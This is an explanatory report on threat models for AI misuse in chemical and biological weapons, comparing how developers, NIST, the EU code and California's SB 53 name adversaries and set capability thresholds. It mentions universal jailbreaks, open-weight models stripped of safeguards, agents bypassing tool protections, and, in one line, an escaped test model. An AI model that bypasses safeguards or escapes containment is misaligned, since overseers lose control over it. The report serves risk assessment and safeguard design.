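# Threat models for AI misuse: identifying adversaries before designing chemical and biological weapons safeguards

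## What a threat model contains and why it comes before safeguards

A threat model is a written account of who might cause a harm, why, with what resources, and by what general route. It also describes what part a particular technology plays. Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write threat models to work out whether a model could help someone obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Most published work concerns chemical and biological weapons.

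Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that the term "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, someone who intends the harm. The broader term "risk modelling", used in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also covers harms that nobody intends.

### The parts of a threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile names the malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they could use the model, and how that use would cause harm. An appendix on chemical and biological misuse adds the expertise, time, materials, and access to AI models that those people already have.

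That gives six parts. The table fills them in, without technical detail, for two very different adversaries.

| Part | A lone novice | A state laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | One person with basic scientific schooling | Teams of specialists working for a government |
| Aim | Personal or ideological | Strategic advantage |
| Existing resources | Spare time, savings, the internet | Expert staff, equipped facilities, public money |
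| General route | Repeat something others have done | Improve on what exists, or make something new |
| Role of AI | Stand in for missing training and colleagues | Speed up work that would go ahead anyway |
| Size of harm | Depends mostly on whether the attempt works at all | Depends mostly on how far the result exceeds existing weapons |

Suppose a model gives a novice and a state laboratory the same clear explanation of why a routine laboratory procedure keeps failing. The novice has nobody else to ask, so the explanation may decide whether the attempt continues. The laboratory's staff could have asked a colleague, so it saves them an hour. NIST calls this difference the counterfactual effect, and notes that some adversaries already have a high chance of success without any AI. If the model instead gave both an original research idea, the laboratory could start testing it, but the novice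 could neither judge it nor act on it.

A novice and a government require different safeguards. A classifier, which is a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks prohibited subjects, can prevent a novice from getting help with known weapons. It does little against a government that already has the knowledge and might steal the model or build its own. To guard against that government, the developer needs strong security around the model's weights (the parameters that make it work). In its safety framework, Google DeepMind justifies lighter security by arguing that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of cybercrime syndicates. That argument would fail if the company had a state in mind.

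The general route to harm also affects the choice of safeguard. According to *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI concluded that anyone misusing its Agent product to make a biological weapon would probably have to keep asking it questions for weeks or months. That makes detection feasible, but a filter that reads one message at a time could miss the pattern, which favours monitoring each account over time.

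It is easier to assume that AI contributes to a threat than to show that it does. Causing harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. NIST sorts the obstacles into technical ones, such as missing know-how; operational ones, such as facilities, money and supplier checks; and motivational ones, such as fear of being caught. A model that removes a technical obstacle may leave the operational ones in place. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop where participants began with a widely cited fear about AI and biological weapons, then took the viewpoint of a hypothetical attacker. They found that using the specific AI capability they were considering would have made the attacker's work slower and more complicated than using simpler alternatives. One workshop on one capability cannot settle the wider question, but a team that had skipped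 the exercise would have built its defences against the wrong risk.

### Uplift, marginal risk and thresholds

Uplift is the improvement in an adversary's chance of success, speed or scale that a model brings. For the chance of success it is a simple difference:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with baseline tools)

Both terms depend on the adversary. In a hypothetical case, a novice whose chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 becomes ten times as likely to succeed, though the gain is under a tenth of a percentage point. A state programme whose chance rises from 90% to 91% gains more in absolute terms but is barely more dangerous than before. A claim of "significant uplift" therefore means little unless its author specifies the adversary and the baseline for comparison.

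Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools and models already allow. A new model can give a novice a large uplift over a search engine and still add little marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download. The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal, and developers have chosen different ones. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, compared its members' policies in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's was the online resources of 2023, and Amazon's was other public research and tools.

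A baseline fixed to one year keeps comparisons consistent, but it becomes less realistic as the conditions adversaries operate in change. A moving baseline stays realistic but has a worse flaw, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls "risk creep". If each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, every release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing. A fixed baseline can also put a careful developer at a commercial disadvantage by holding it back while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The Forum left open which baseline to use.

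A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A threshold based on risk itself, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm, would be more direct. But risk is much harder to measure, so capability thresholds are the most common kind in biosafety, according to the Forum. Its members had roughly converged on a threshold of whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources, though "significantly" has no agreed meaning. The Forum also cautions that information alone may not be enough without a laboratory and materials, so crossing the threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards.

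Developers publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that must be in place if a model reaches a given capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Anthropic applied this kind of rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company switched on stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science and engineering backgrounds to develop such weapons.

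The adversary is part of the "if" condition. If "people with basic backgrounds" were changed to "experts", the developer would need different tests and might reach a different answer about the same model. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

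Even the details of testing depend on the threat model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the frameworks of twelve developers and found that some sketch an adversary in detail, some use only labels such as "well-resourced", and some name no adversary. Zhang then asks whether a tester should allow a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. The answer depends on how long the imagined adversary could keep trying, so testers can't get it from a framework that names no adversary.

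Naming an adversary is only the start of a threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework 2% for its risk-modelling method, although the framework specifies an adversary with "only introductory biology experience". The assessors found no defined method for working out how that person would go from using the model to causing harm.

### Chatbots, agents and biological design tools

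In this context, "AI" includes at least two kinds of system that help different people. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished large language models from biological design tools. Large language models learn mainly from human language and can explain, advise and troubleshoot, while biological design tools learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink argued that language models mainly allow more people to use existing knowledge, whereas design tools mainly extend what already sophisticated groups could do.

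Language models and design tools also differ in who builds them. A few rich companies build the leading language models, and each can put safeguards on its own product. Design tools are more scattered. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Many of these tools are harmless, but no single company could put safeguards on them all.

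A threat model that pairs novices with chatbots and experts with biological design tools also needs an entry for novices who use AI agents to run those tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes agents as general-purpose systems that act independently, use tools and interact with their surroundings to achieve goals. Many design tools require programming skill and biological training, but an agent may take over much of that work, including choosing a tool and interpreting its results, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

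Safeguards have to follow from the threat model. The Forum notes that agents may ignore or bypass protections inside a single tool. Warning signs may also be spread across an agent's tool calls, code and data access, so monitoring built for conversations will miss some of them.

### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model runs it on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, update its filters, ban users or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can do none of these things after release. Zhang treats this irreversibility as the reason to characterise adversaries before an open release, because a mistaken threat model can be corrected later only for a closed product. The safeguards that remain after an open release are mostly those the developer applied during training and those society maintains outside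 AI.

Open release also changes what an adversary needs to know, because a novice who lacks the skill to disable a model's safeguards may be able to use a model that somebody else has altered. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes in its second key update that people have already modified numerous open-weight models to disable their safeguards. The same update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Zhang reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's frontier closed model on one measure of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

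The usual argument for releasing a model despite its risks is that it adds little marginal risk if it only repeats what is already inexpensive and accessible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this but adds that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm will follow, because later modification can weaken a model's protections. Each open release also permanently raises the baseline for judging the next developer's model, because nobody can recall a model once it is openly released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it remains unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

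### From known attackers to people who have not yet acted

The practice came from cybersecurity. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides a computer intrusion into seven stages, from the attacker's first reconnaissance to the final objective, so that defenders can look for a stage to interrupt. MITRE ATT&CK, a knowledge base from the non-profit MITRE, catalogues tactics that attackers have used in real incidents. Both are based on many observed attacks. As Zhang notes, they describe what adversaries have done, whereas an AI developer must reason about people who have not yet acted, and must do so before release.

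Chemical and biological attacks are rare, and NIST lists the limited historical record among the main difficulties in estimating baseline risk. Developers have to rely on old cases, expert judgement and whatever information governments will share. Anthropic concedes that governments know more than it does about threat actors' plans and intentions. Much of any threat model in this field is therefore informed conjecture, and NIST advises developers to plan from the start to add new profiles as evidence arrives.

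### The order of the work

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic sets out the threat model for known chemical and biological weapons first, then the relevant AI models, their capabilities, and the company's mitigations. Spelled out in full, the work runs as follows:

1. Name the adversary.
2. Describe that adversary's skills, people, equipment, money and time.
3. Decide which adversaries and aims come first.
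4. Test what AI adds for each of them.
5. Turn the results into an estimate of risk.
6. Choose safeguards to fit.
7. Check the threat model against real incidents, and revise it.
8. Decide how much to publish.

A developer that begins at step 6 can report how often its classifier blocks a test question, but it can't tell whether the people it worries about would ask that question. In practice the steps repeat, and the team may return to step 1 after an incident at step 7.

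Fully specified threat models are mostly confidential, because a detailed account of how an attack might succeed could help an attacker. Outsiders work from published summaries: framework thresholds, risk reports, government guidance, and studies that describe an adversary in a line or two. Readers can use these to judge whether a developer's categories make sense and whether its tests match them, but they can't see most of the underlying scenarios.

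## How developers and governments name the adversary

Most published safety frameworks describe, at least briefly, the adversaries the developer has in mind. That description affects who takes part in the developer's tests, which results count as alarming, and how strong the safeguards must be.

### Six developers side by side

The table compares the wording that six large developers use for chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's entries come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The rest come from Zhang, who extracted every description of an adversary from the frameworks in force on 21 April 2026.

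| Developer and date | Skill | Group size | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 (known weapons) | "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Individuals or groups | None given |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (novel weapons) | For example, recent PhDs from top programmes | A team | For example, "millions of dollars" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background"; separately, "an expert" | None given | None given |
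| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None given | None given | "low to medium resourced" |
| Meta, April 2026 | "low and moderate skill"; separately, "high-skilled" | "Small cells"; separately, a group | "well-resourced"; "extensive resources" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "medium-skilled" (for example, STEM education); separately, PhD-level experts | None given | None given |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | None given | None given |

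Developers can give the same person different labels. Anthropic would say that someone with a bachelor's degree in chemistry has a basic background, and OpenAI would call that person a "novice", but Microsoft gives a STEM education as its example of medium skill. If all three companies ran the same test with the same graduates, Anthropic and OpenAI would report a result about beginners, while Microsoft would report one about people with medium skill.

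Google DeepMind grades its adversaries by resources rather than expertise. A retired virologist working alone and a teenager with no training are both low-resourced, but a model would help them in very different ways. Amazon defines its adversary only by a lack of expertise in weapons, which covers a structural engineer, a nurse and a school-leaver alike.

The table supports the Frontier Model Forum's finding that its members had roughly converged on a non-expert threshold, since every developer that grades skill has an entry below expert level. Most of the industry starts with non-experts, though whether they deserve that priority is disputed.

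The agreement leaves open how many novices a model must enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI's threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If ten million people have a relevant basic background, that is the difference between enabling a thousand people and enabling all ten million. Few people in either group would ever want a weapon, but the gap is far too wide for the word "novice" to cover both cases. An evaluator could reasonably pass or fail the same model depending on the reading.

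### CB-1: known weapons and people with basic training

Anthropic divides the problem into two threat models, CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The weapons are "non-novel", meaning that somebody has made them or something like them before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) adds that these people have limited resources.

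Every part of that definition narrows the threat. The person has to end up with a weapon and be able to use it, so a model that explains one stage well but leaves them stuck at the next has not clearly met the definition. Small-scale poisonings fall outside it. Whether a model qualifies also depends largely on how "significantly" is interpreted, and Anthropic attaches no number to that word.

Anthropic now treats its most capable models as having reached CB-1. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic reported that the model could give specific, actionable information and might save even experts substantial time. The company runs real-time classifiers, exempts users it has vetted, pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and uses security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. It judges the remaining risk "very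 low but not negligible".

The standard that these safeguards have to meet also names the adversary. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer be able to show convincingly that neither using a model nor stealing it would make "individual users and relatively small teams" much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Earlier versions of the policy attached a fixed list of controls to each level of capability. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, and now prefers to specify what argument a developer should make and which actors it should address. Defining the adversary vaguely therefore does more harm than it used to, because developers no longer have a fixed list of controls to rely on.

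The choice of adversary can directly shape a safeguard. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who intends to steal the model, from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It reasoned that the misuse threat involves large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across most questions in a domain, is more likely than theft to give them that access. This argument is sound if the adversaries are many scattered novices, but it is much weaker if the adversary is a single well-funded team, which needs only one copy of the model and could pay an insider to get it.

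### CB-2: novel weapons and well-resourced teams

CB-2 concerns weapons that nobody has made before. Under the wording in force since May 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. In practice, a well-resourced team using the model could do the whole job, from design to deployment, where it would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's footnotes pin down the terms:

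- **The weapon** could cause an event with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.
- **The team** might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading international programmes.
- **The specialists** it would otherwise need are few, perhaps hundreds.
- **The comparison** is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

These notes make CB-2 one of the more precise adversary descriptions any developer has published, but they exclude some actors. A national weapons programme that already employs one of those specialists doesn't need a model to replace them, so a model could greatly speed up its work without crossing the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged something close to this when it assessed Opus 4.8. The company expected limited uplift for actors who could not already develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might accelerate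 those with existing expertise.

If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic commits to less than the size of the threat might suggest. It would extend protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider set of uses, covering the most likely routes to this harm. It would also identify the most worrying pathways and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early. Anthropic includes security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The recommended level is roughly "SL4" on a scale from the think tank RAND, which is intended to withstand routine operations by the most capable cyber organisations.

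### What the May 2026 change did to the trigger

Anthropic has changed the adversary in one of its thresholds more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs". By February 2026 the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" "moderately resourced threat actors", such as expert-backed teams. Anthropic judged that month that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this test. But as Zhang notes, the company also admitted that it could not confidently rule out help to moderately resourced state programmes, and warned that it might soon be impossible to get a clear answer. Three months later it replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute".

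A hypothetical model might halve the time a team spends on background research but be unable to tell a promising idea from a hopeless one. One could fairly argue that it significantly helps under the old wording, but it does not cross the threshold under the new wording because the team still needs a specialist to choose between the ideas.

Almost any capable research assistant "significantly helps" somebody, so models that save time without making a new weapon feasible could have crossed the old threshold. The new threshold is whether a model can do a particular specialist's job, which is easier to test, and the 2023 baseline gives evaluators a fixed point of comparison.

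*Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, makes the critics' main complaint, which is that the new test treats scarce expertise as the only bottleneck that counts and assumes that a novel pathogen requires it. The commentary argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, which it says weakens the policy. It also objects that Anthropic's system card called the change a clarification of what the earlier threshold had meant, while the policy's change log calls it a revision. Anthropic defended the label by arguing that its past reasons for finding a model below the old threshold would also show it to be below the new one.

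That argument doesn't establish that the two thresholds are equivalent. A model that fails an easy test will usually fail a harder one too, so Anthropic's statement would also be true if the company had raised the threshold. To show equivalence, Anthropic would also need to show that a model that crossed the old threshold would cross the new one, and the example of the hypothetical research assistant suggests that it would not.

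"Strictly harder" is a slight overstatement. In February, Anthropic described the threat as damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19, while the new footnote requires only comparable damage. The change therefore included more weapons but narrowed the kind of help that counts. I expect the limit on help to matter more in practice, because evaluators spend most of their effort on what a model can do and have little means of measuring how much damage a hypothetical weapon would do.

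Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest example of the new wording's effect. Anthropic found that the model did not cross CB-2, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is very close to the old test's wording, "significantly help", under which Anthropic would have found it much harder to justify the same conclusion. The statement doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, because Anthropic did not specify how destructive the resulting weapons might be.

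Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains this partly by citing sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and state weapons programmes that access to frontier AI could accelerate. These are largely the adversaries of CB-2, and the blocking resembles the wider protection that crossing CB-2 would require. Anthropic therefore applied much of the safeguard without declaring the threshold crossed. That is better than declaring it crossed without applying the safeguard, but it leaves outsiders relying on a discretionary measure that Anthropic could relax without first showing that anything about the threshold had changed.

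The new wording also affects what counts as evidence. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". According to *MCNAIR's Review of the CB risk determination*, most of the case for that judgement rests on the model's failure to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance when people tested it. These abilities are reasonable to look for in a substitute for a top specialist, but they are hard to score automatically, so the determination relies on slow and expensive exercises with human participants.

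Anthropic skipped such exercises for Opus 4.8 because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos Preview, which had already fallen short of CB-2. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions that decision because Anthropic had just rewritten the threshold and Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two relevant evaluations. The first objection seems weaker. A model that cannot significantly help a team is unlikely to substitute for a specialist the team lacks, except perhaps for weapons that only the new wording covers. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's reason for skipping the exercises holds only if Opus 4.8 is no stronger in any respect that matters.

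### OpenAI's novices and experts

OpenAI also separates known weapons from novel ones, but it puts the expert in a different place. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 written to meet legal requirements, sets out three tiers, the upper two of which closely match those thresholds:

- **Tier 1:** The model offers little beyond public information, or gives experts minor help.
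- **Tier 2 ("High"):** The model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.
- **Tier 3 ("Critical"):** The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment.

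The adversary in OpenAI's top tier, Critical, is an expert, whereas the adversary in Anthropic's CB-2 lacks an expert. A model that helped a leading specialist invent something new could therefore reach Critical without crossing Anthropic's threshold. Conversely, a model that let a well-funded team of recent graduates do without a specialist might cross CB-2, but OpenAI would have to decide whether recent graduates are experts before it could apply its Critical threshold.

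The second route into Tier 3 depends on what the model can do with laboratory equipment, not on any human adversary. This is a sensible backstop, because skill is much less of a barrier once a machine can do the skilled work. However, it doesn't address who could get such equipment, which a threat model would still have to cover.

Anthropic and OpenAI attach these consequences to their thresholds:

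| Threshold | Who gains | Weapon | What the developer undertakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known | Classifiers, vetted exemptions, continual testing for jailbreaks, controls against weight theft |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Novel | Comparable protections over more uses, plus recommendations to policymakers |
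| OpenAI High | Novices | Known | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or anyone with a sufficiently autonomous system | Novel, or regulated if the system works alone | Safeguards during development as well |

The standard of proof for crossing a threshold matters as much as the threshold's wording. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. *OpenAI's ChatGPT agent*, the system card, acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic took the same approach to its novice threshold that year, but it has declared the CB-2 threshold uncrossed while admitting uncertainty. Safeguards are much less likely to be triggered when both the threshold and the standard of proof are demanding than when only one is.

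OpenAI's wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had decided to replace the *Preparedness Framework* because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. Cybersecurity and an escaped test model prompted the decision, rather than biology. The company was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when *OpenAI's Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

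### Who gives detail and who names nobody

Of the twelve developers in Zhang's survey, the AI company Magic describes an adversary in the most detail. It describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing trying to break critical infrastructure. A tester could build an evaluation around that description. For CBRN weapons, however, Magic refers to a "non-expert malicious actor or an expert", which covers any level of expertise.

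Some developers fall between those extremes, using labels without defining them. Meta's framework covers the widest range of CBRN adversaries in the survey, from small cells with little skill to highly skilled groups with extensive resources. Zhang objects that readers can't tell from labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced" where one category ends and the next begins. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an adversary for either CBRN or cyber misuse.

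Several of the same companies promise realistic testing. Meta aims to "model competent, incentivized adversaries" and to take account of their money, computing power, materials and laboratory access. Zhang argues that realism depends on the actor. An evaluation that is realistic for a state laboratory assumes far more skill and resources than a lone graduate has, so nobody can check a promise of realism until the developer describes the actor it is imitating. Zhang proposes six attributes for that description, including technical sophistication and time horizon.

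The survey covers only what companies publish, so a label that appears without a definition may be fully defined in a confidential document. The survey is also out of date on one point. Zhang asks what "well-resourced" means, and a month after the survey's cut-off Anthropic answered for CB-2 with an example that involves millions of dollars and recent PhDs. Although this is only an example, it is specific enough for outsiders to dispute.

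The largest gap concerns open-weight models. Zhang finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have disclosed little publicly about adversaries. A mistake by these developers would also be the most serious. They may have unpublished threat models, but governments and other developers can't examine them.

Radiological and nuclear weapons get little attention. Anthropic's March 2025 addition covered CBRN weapons as a whole, but the two weapons thresholds in its current policy cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI, which explains its priorities at more length, concentrates on biology because the potential harm is greater. It also argues that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that anyone building a nuclear weapon would need fissile material and specialised equipment.

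Those are good reasons for leaving much of the nuclear work to governments. They apply less well to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't require a working nuclear device. OpenAI groups the two together, though the adversaries could be quite different. It has said it will keep developing threat models for both and consult national security bodies about how to assess them.

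### What official texts ask for

The official texts most relevant to these frameworks are guidance from NIST, a European code of practice, and a Californian law. The NIST guidance is the least binding of the three, but it recommends describing adversaries in the most detail.

The 2025 version of NIST's guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, is a draft that includes threat profiles. A developer that followed it would have to name an adversary, but compliance is voluntary.

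The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "malicious actors" without specifying their skill, numbers or money. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, lists CBRN weapons among the risks that signatories must assess, using scenarios and risk modelling. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they are meeting legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began to apply to new general-purpose models in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin in August 2026.

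The code is stricter about theft. Signatories must specify which threat actors their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, but they have much more freedom in describing who might misuse their models. This imbalance is odd, since someone who opens an account can misuse a model without stealing it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These risks include a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The phrase describes the quality of the help but not who receives it. Expert-level advice might greatly improve a novice's chances and be of little use to an expert, but the law does not require developers to distinguish between them.

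OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian law and the European code. The framework's general definition of CBRN risk mentions only "malicious actors". Novices and experts appear in the risk tiers, which OpenAI largely carried over from its earlier policy. Similarly, according to Zhang, Anthropic's compliance framework of March 2026 repeats the phrase about basic technical backgrounds from its voluntary policy.

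For now, companies mostly choose for themselves which adversaries to name in these legal documents. Zhang observes that governments have so far focused on transparency and have rarely prescribed technical measures. Publication lets outsiders compare companies' wording, but if a framework named no misuse adversary, a Californian regulator would struggle to identify a provision of SB 53 that the developer had broken.

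## Describing an adversary's skills, people, equipment, money and time

Zhang proposes rating an adversary on six attributes instead of using labels such as "low-skilled". Each attribute has four or five tiers, for a total of 29. A complete profile has one tier from each attribute, or a range of tiers where the evaluator is unsure.

Zhang looked for concerns that recur in earlier threat analysis, including RAND's scheme for grading people who might steal an AI model, a study of how to deter weapons of mass destruction, and the Cyber Kill Chain. All six attributes describe capacity, meaning what a person or group could do, whatever their reasons.

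| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S1–S5) | Prompts existing products; runs a model on systems they control; builds tools and workflows around models; alters a model's weights; extends what anyone can do | A standard vocabulary for describing cyber attackers |
| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | Lacks relevant knowledge; knows concepts and can follow protocols; has some specific expertise and can plan an approach; works and troubleshoots independently; has intuitive mastery | Research on how people acquire skill |
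| Organisational capacity (C1–C5) | One person or a tiny cluster; a group with informal leadership; a group with defined roles; an organisation with central command; an institution that outlasts its members | A study of 254 cases of terrorist organisation |
| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | Public resources; restricted or institutional access; facilities they control; large-scale, sustained facilities | A cybersecurity model of who owns an attacker's equipment |
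| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; over $10 million | The cost of past attacks |
| Time horizon (T1–T5) | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer | Planning times of past terrorist plots, and the length of computer intrusions |

Rating each attribute separately helps because an adversary who is strong in one is often weak in another. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of homegrown extremists with little money or equipment but strong domain knowledge and plenty of time. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, which Zhang cites for this example, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) instead expect such a cell to ask a model fairly basic questions, whereas a state would start with far more knowledge. Both kinds of cell could exist, so an evaluator can't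 infer a cell's skill from its size.

### Skill with AI

The technical sophistication scale measures only a person's skill with AI, so an expert virologist who types questions into a chatbot belongs in S1, while a machine-learning engineer who hasn't studied biology since school might belong in S4. Zhang adapted the scale from STIX, a standard that governments and companies use to share cyber threat intelligence, and checked it against courses on working with language models.

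The step from S1 to S2 probably matters most to a developer, because people at S2 can run an open-weight model where the developer can't see what they do with it. AI agents make this boundary less clear, because someone who couldn't set up a model alone may be able to have an agent do it.

S4 is a wide tier because it includes both fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, and pre-training, which builds a new one. Zhang's financial scale puts pre-training a frontier model in the top tier, above $10 million, so two people at S4 could need very different budgets to use their skills.

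### Tacit knowledge, and why a degree is a poor guide to skill

Prior domain knowledge is what the adversary already knows about biology, chemistry or another relevant field without help from AI. Much of it is tacit, meaning practical skill that people gain by doing something and working with others, and that is hard to pass on in writing. Zhang draws on the sociologist Harry Collins, who distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. For example, a technician may know that one oven runs hot but never think to mention it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, which is why nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a manual alone. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part, as newcomers to a country learn what counts as polite.

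A language model can most plausibly help with weak tacit knowledge, since that only requires someone to put the knowledge into words. Zhang reports that in tests OpenAI published in August 2025, the best models scored within five percentage points of estimated human expert performance on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. But written tests, too, can only cover knowledge that someone has put into words.

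Automation could also lower the barrier, largely independently of chatbots. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI could erode the barriers of tacit knowledge and "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in and use outside knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. If a machine performs a delicate step, the user no longer needs the manual skill to do it, though someone still has to run the machine and notice when it goes wrong.

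Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), another of Zhang's sources, identifies tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. It sorts people into three groups:

- A novice has a general education but no specific or practical expertise.
- A sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge and expertise in a particular discipline, but no practical experience of developing weapons.
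- An expert has both the advanced theory and the practical experience.

On these definitions, almost everyone with a doctorate in microbiology is a sub-expert, whereas Microsoft's safety framework would call the same people experts.

A degree mostly certifies explicit knowledge, which examiners can test on paper. Two graduates of the same master's course may have very different practical skills if one spent two years at a laboratory bench and the other analysed data. A technician with no degree could be better at the practical work than either. An evaluator placing someone on Zhang's scale therefore needs to ask what that person has done, how often, how recently, and who taught them.

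### People and equipment

Zhang includes organisational capacity because earlier research by Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer linked the size and connectedness of terrorist organisations to how lethal they were. A larger group can divide up the work, keep going after a failure and pass on what it learns.

The tiers adapt a typology that Joshua Kilberg applied to 254 cases from the years 1970 to 2007. Each tier adds one feature to the one below it:

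- C1 is one person, or a cluster of two to four, doing everything.
- C2 adds informal leadership, with roughly four to twelve people.
- C3 adds defined roles, with twelve to thirty.
- C4 adds central command, with thirty to a hundred.
- C5 adds formal ways of keeping knowledge when people leave, with a hundred or more.

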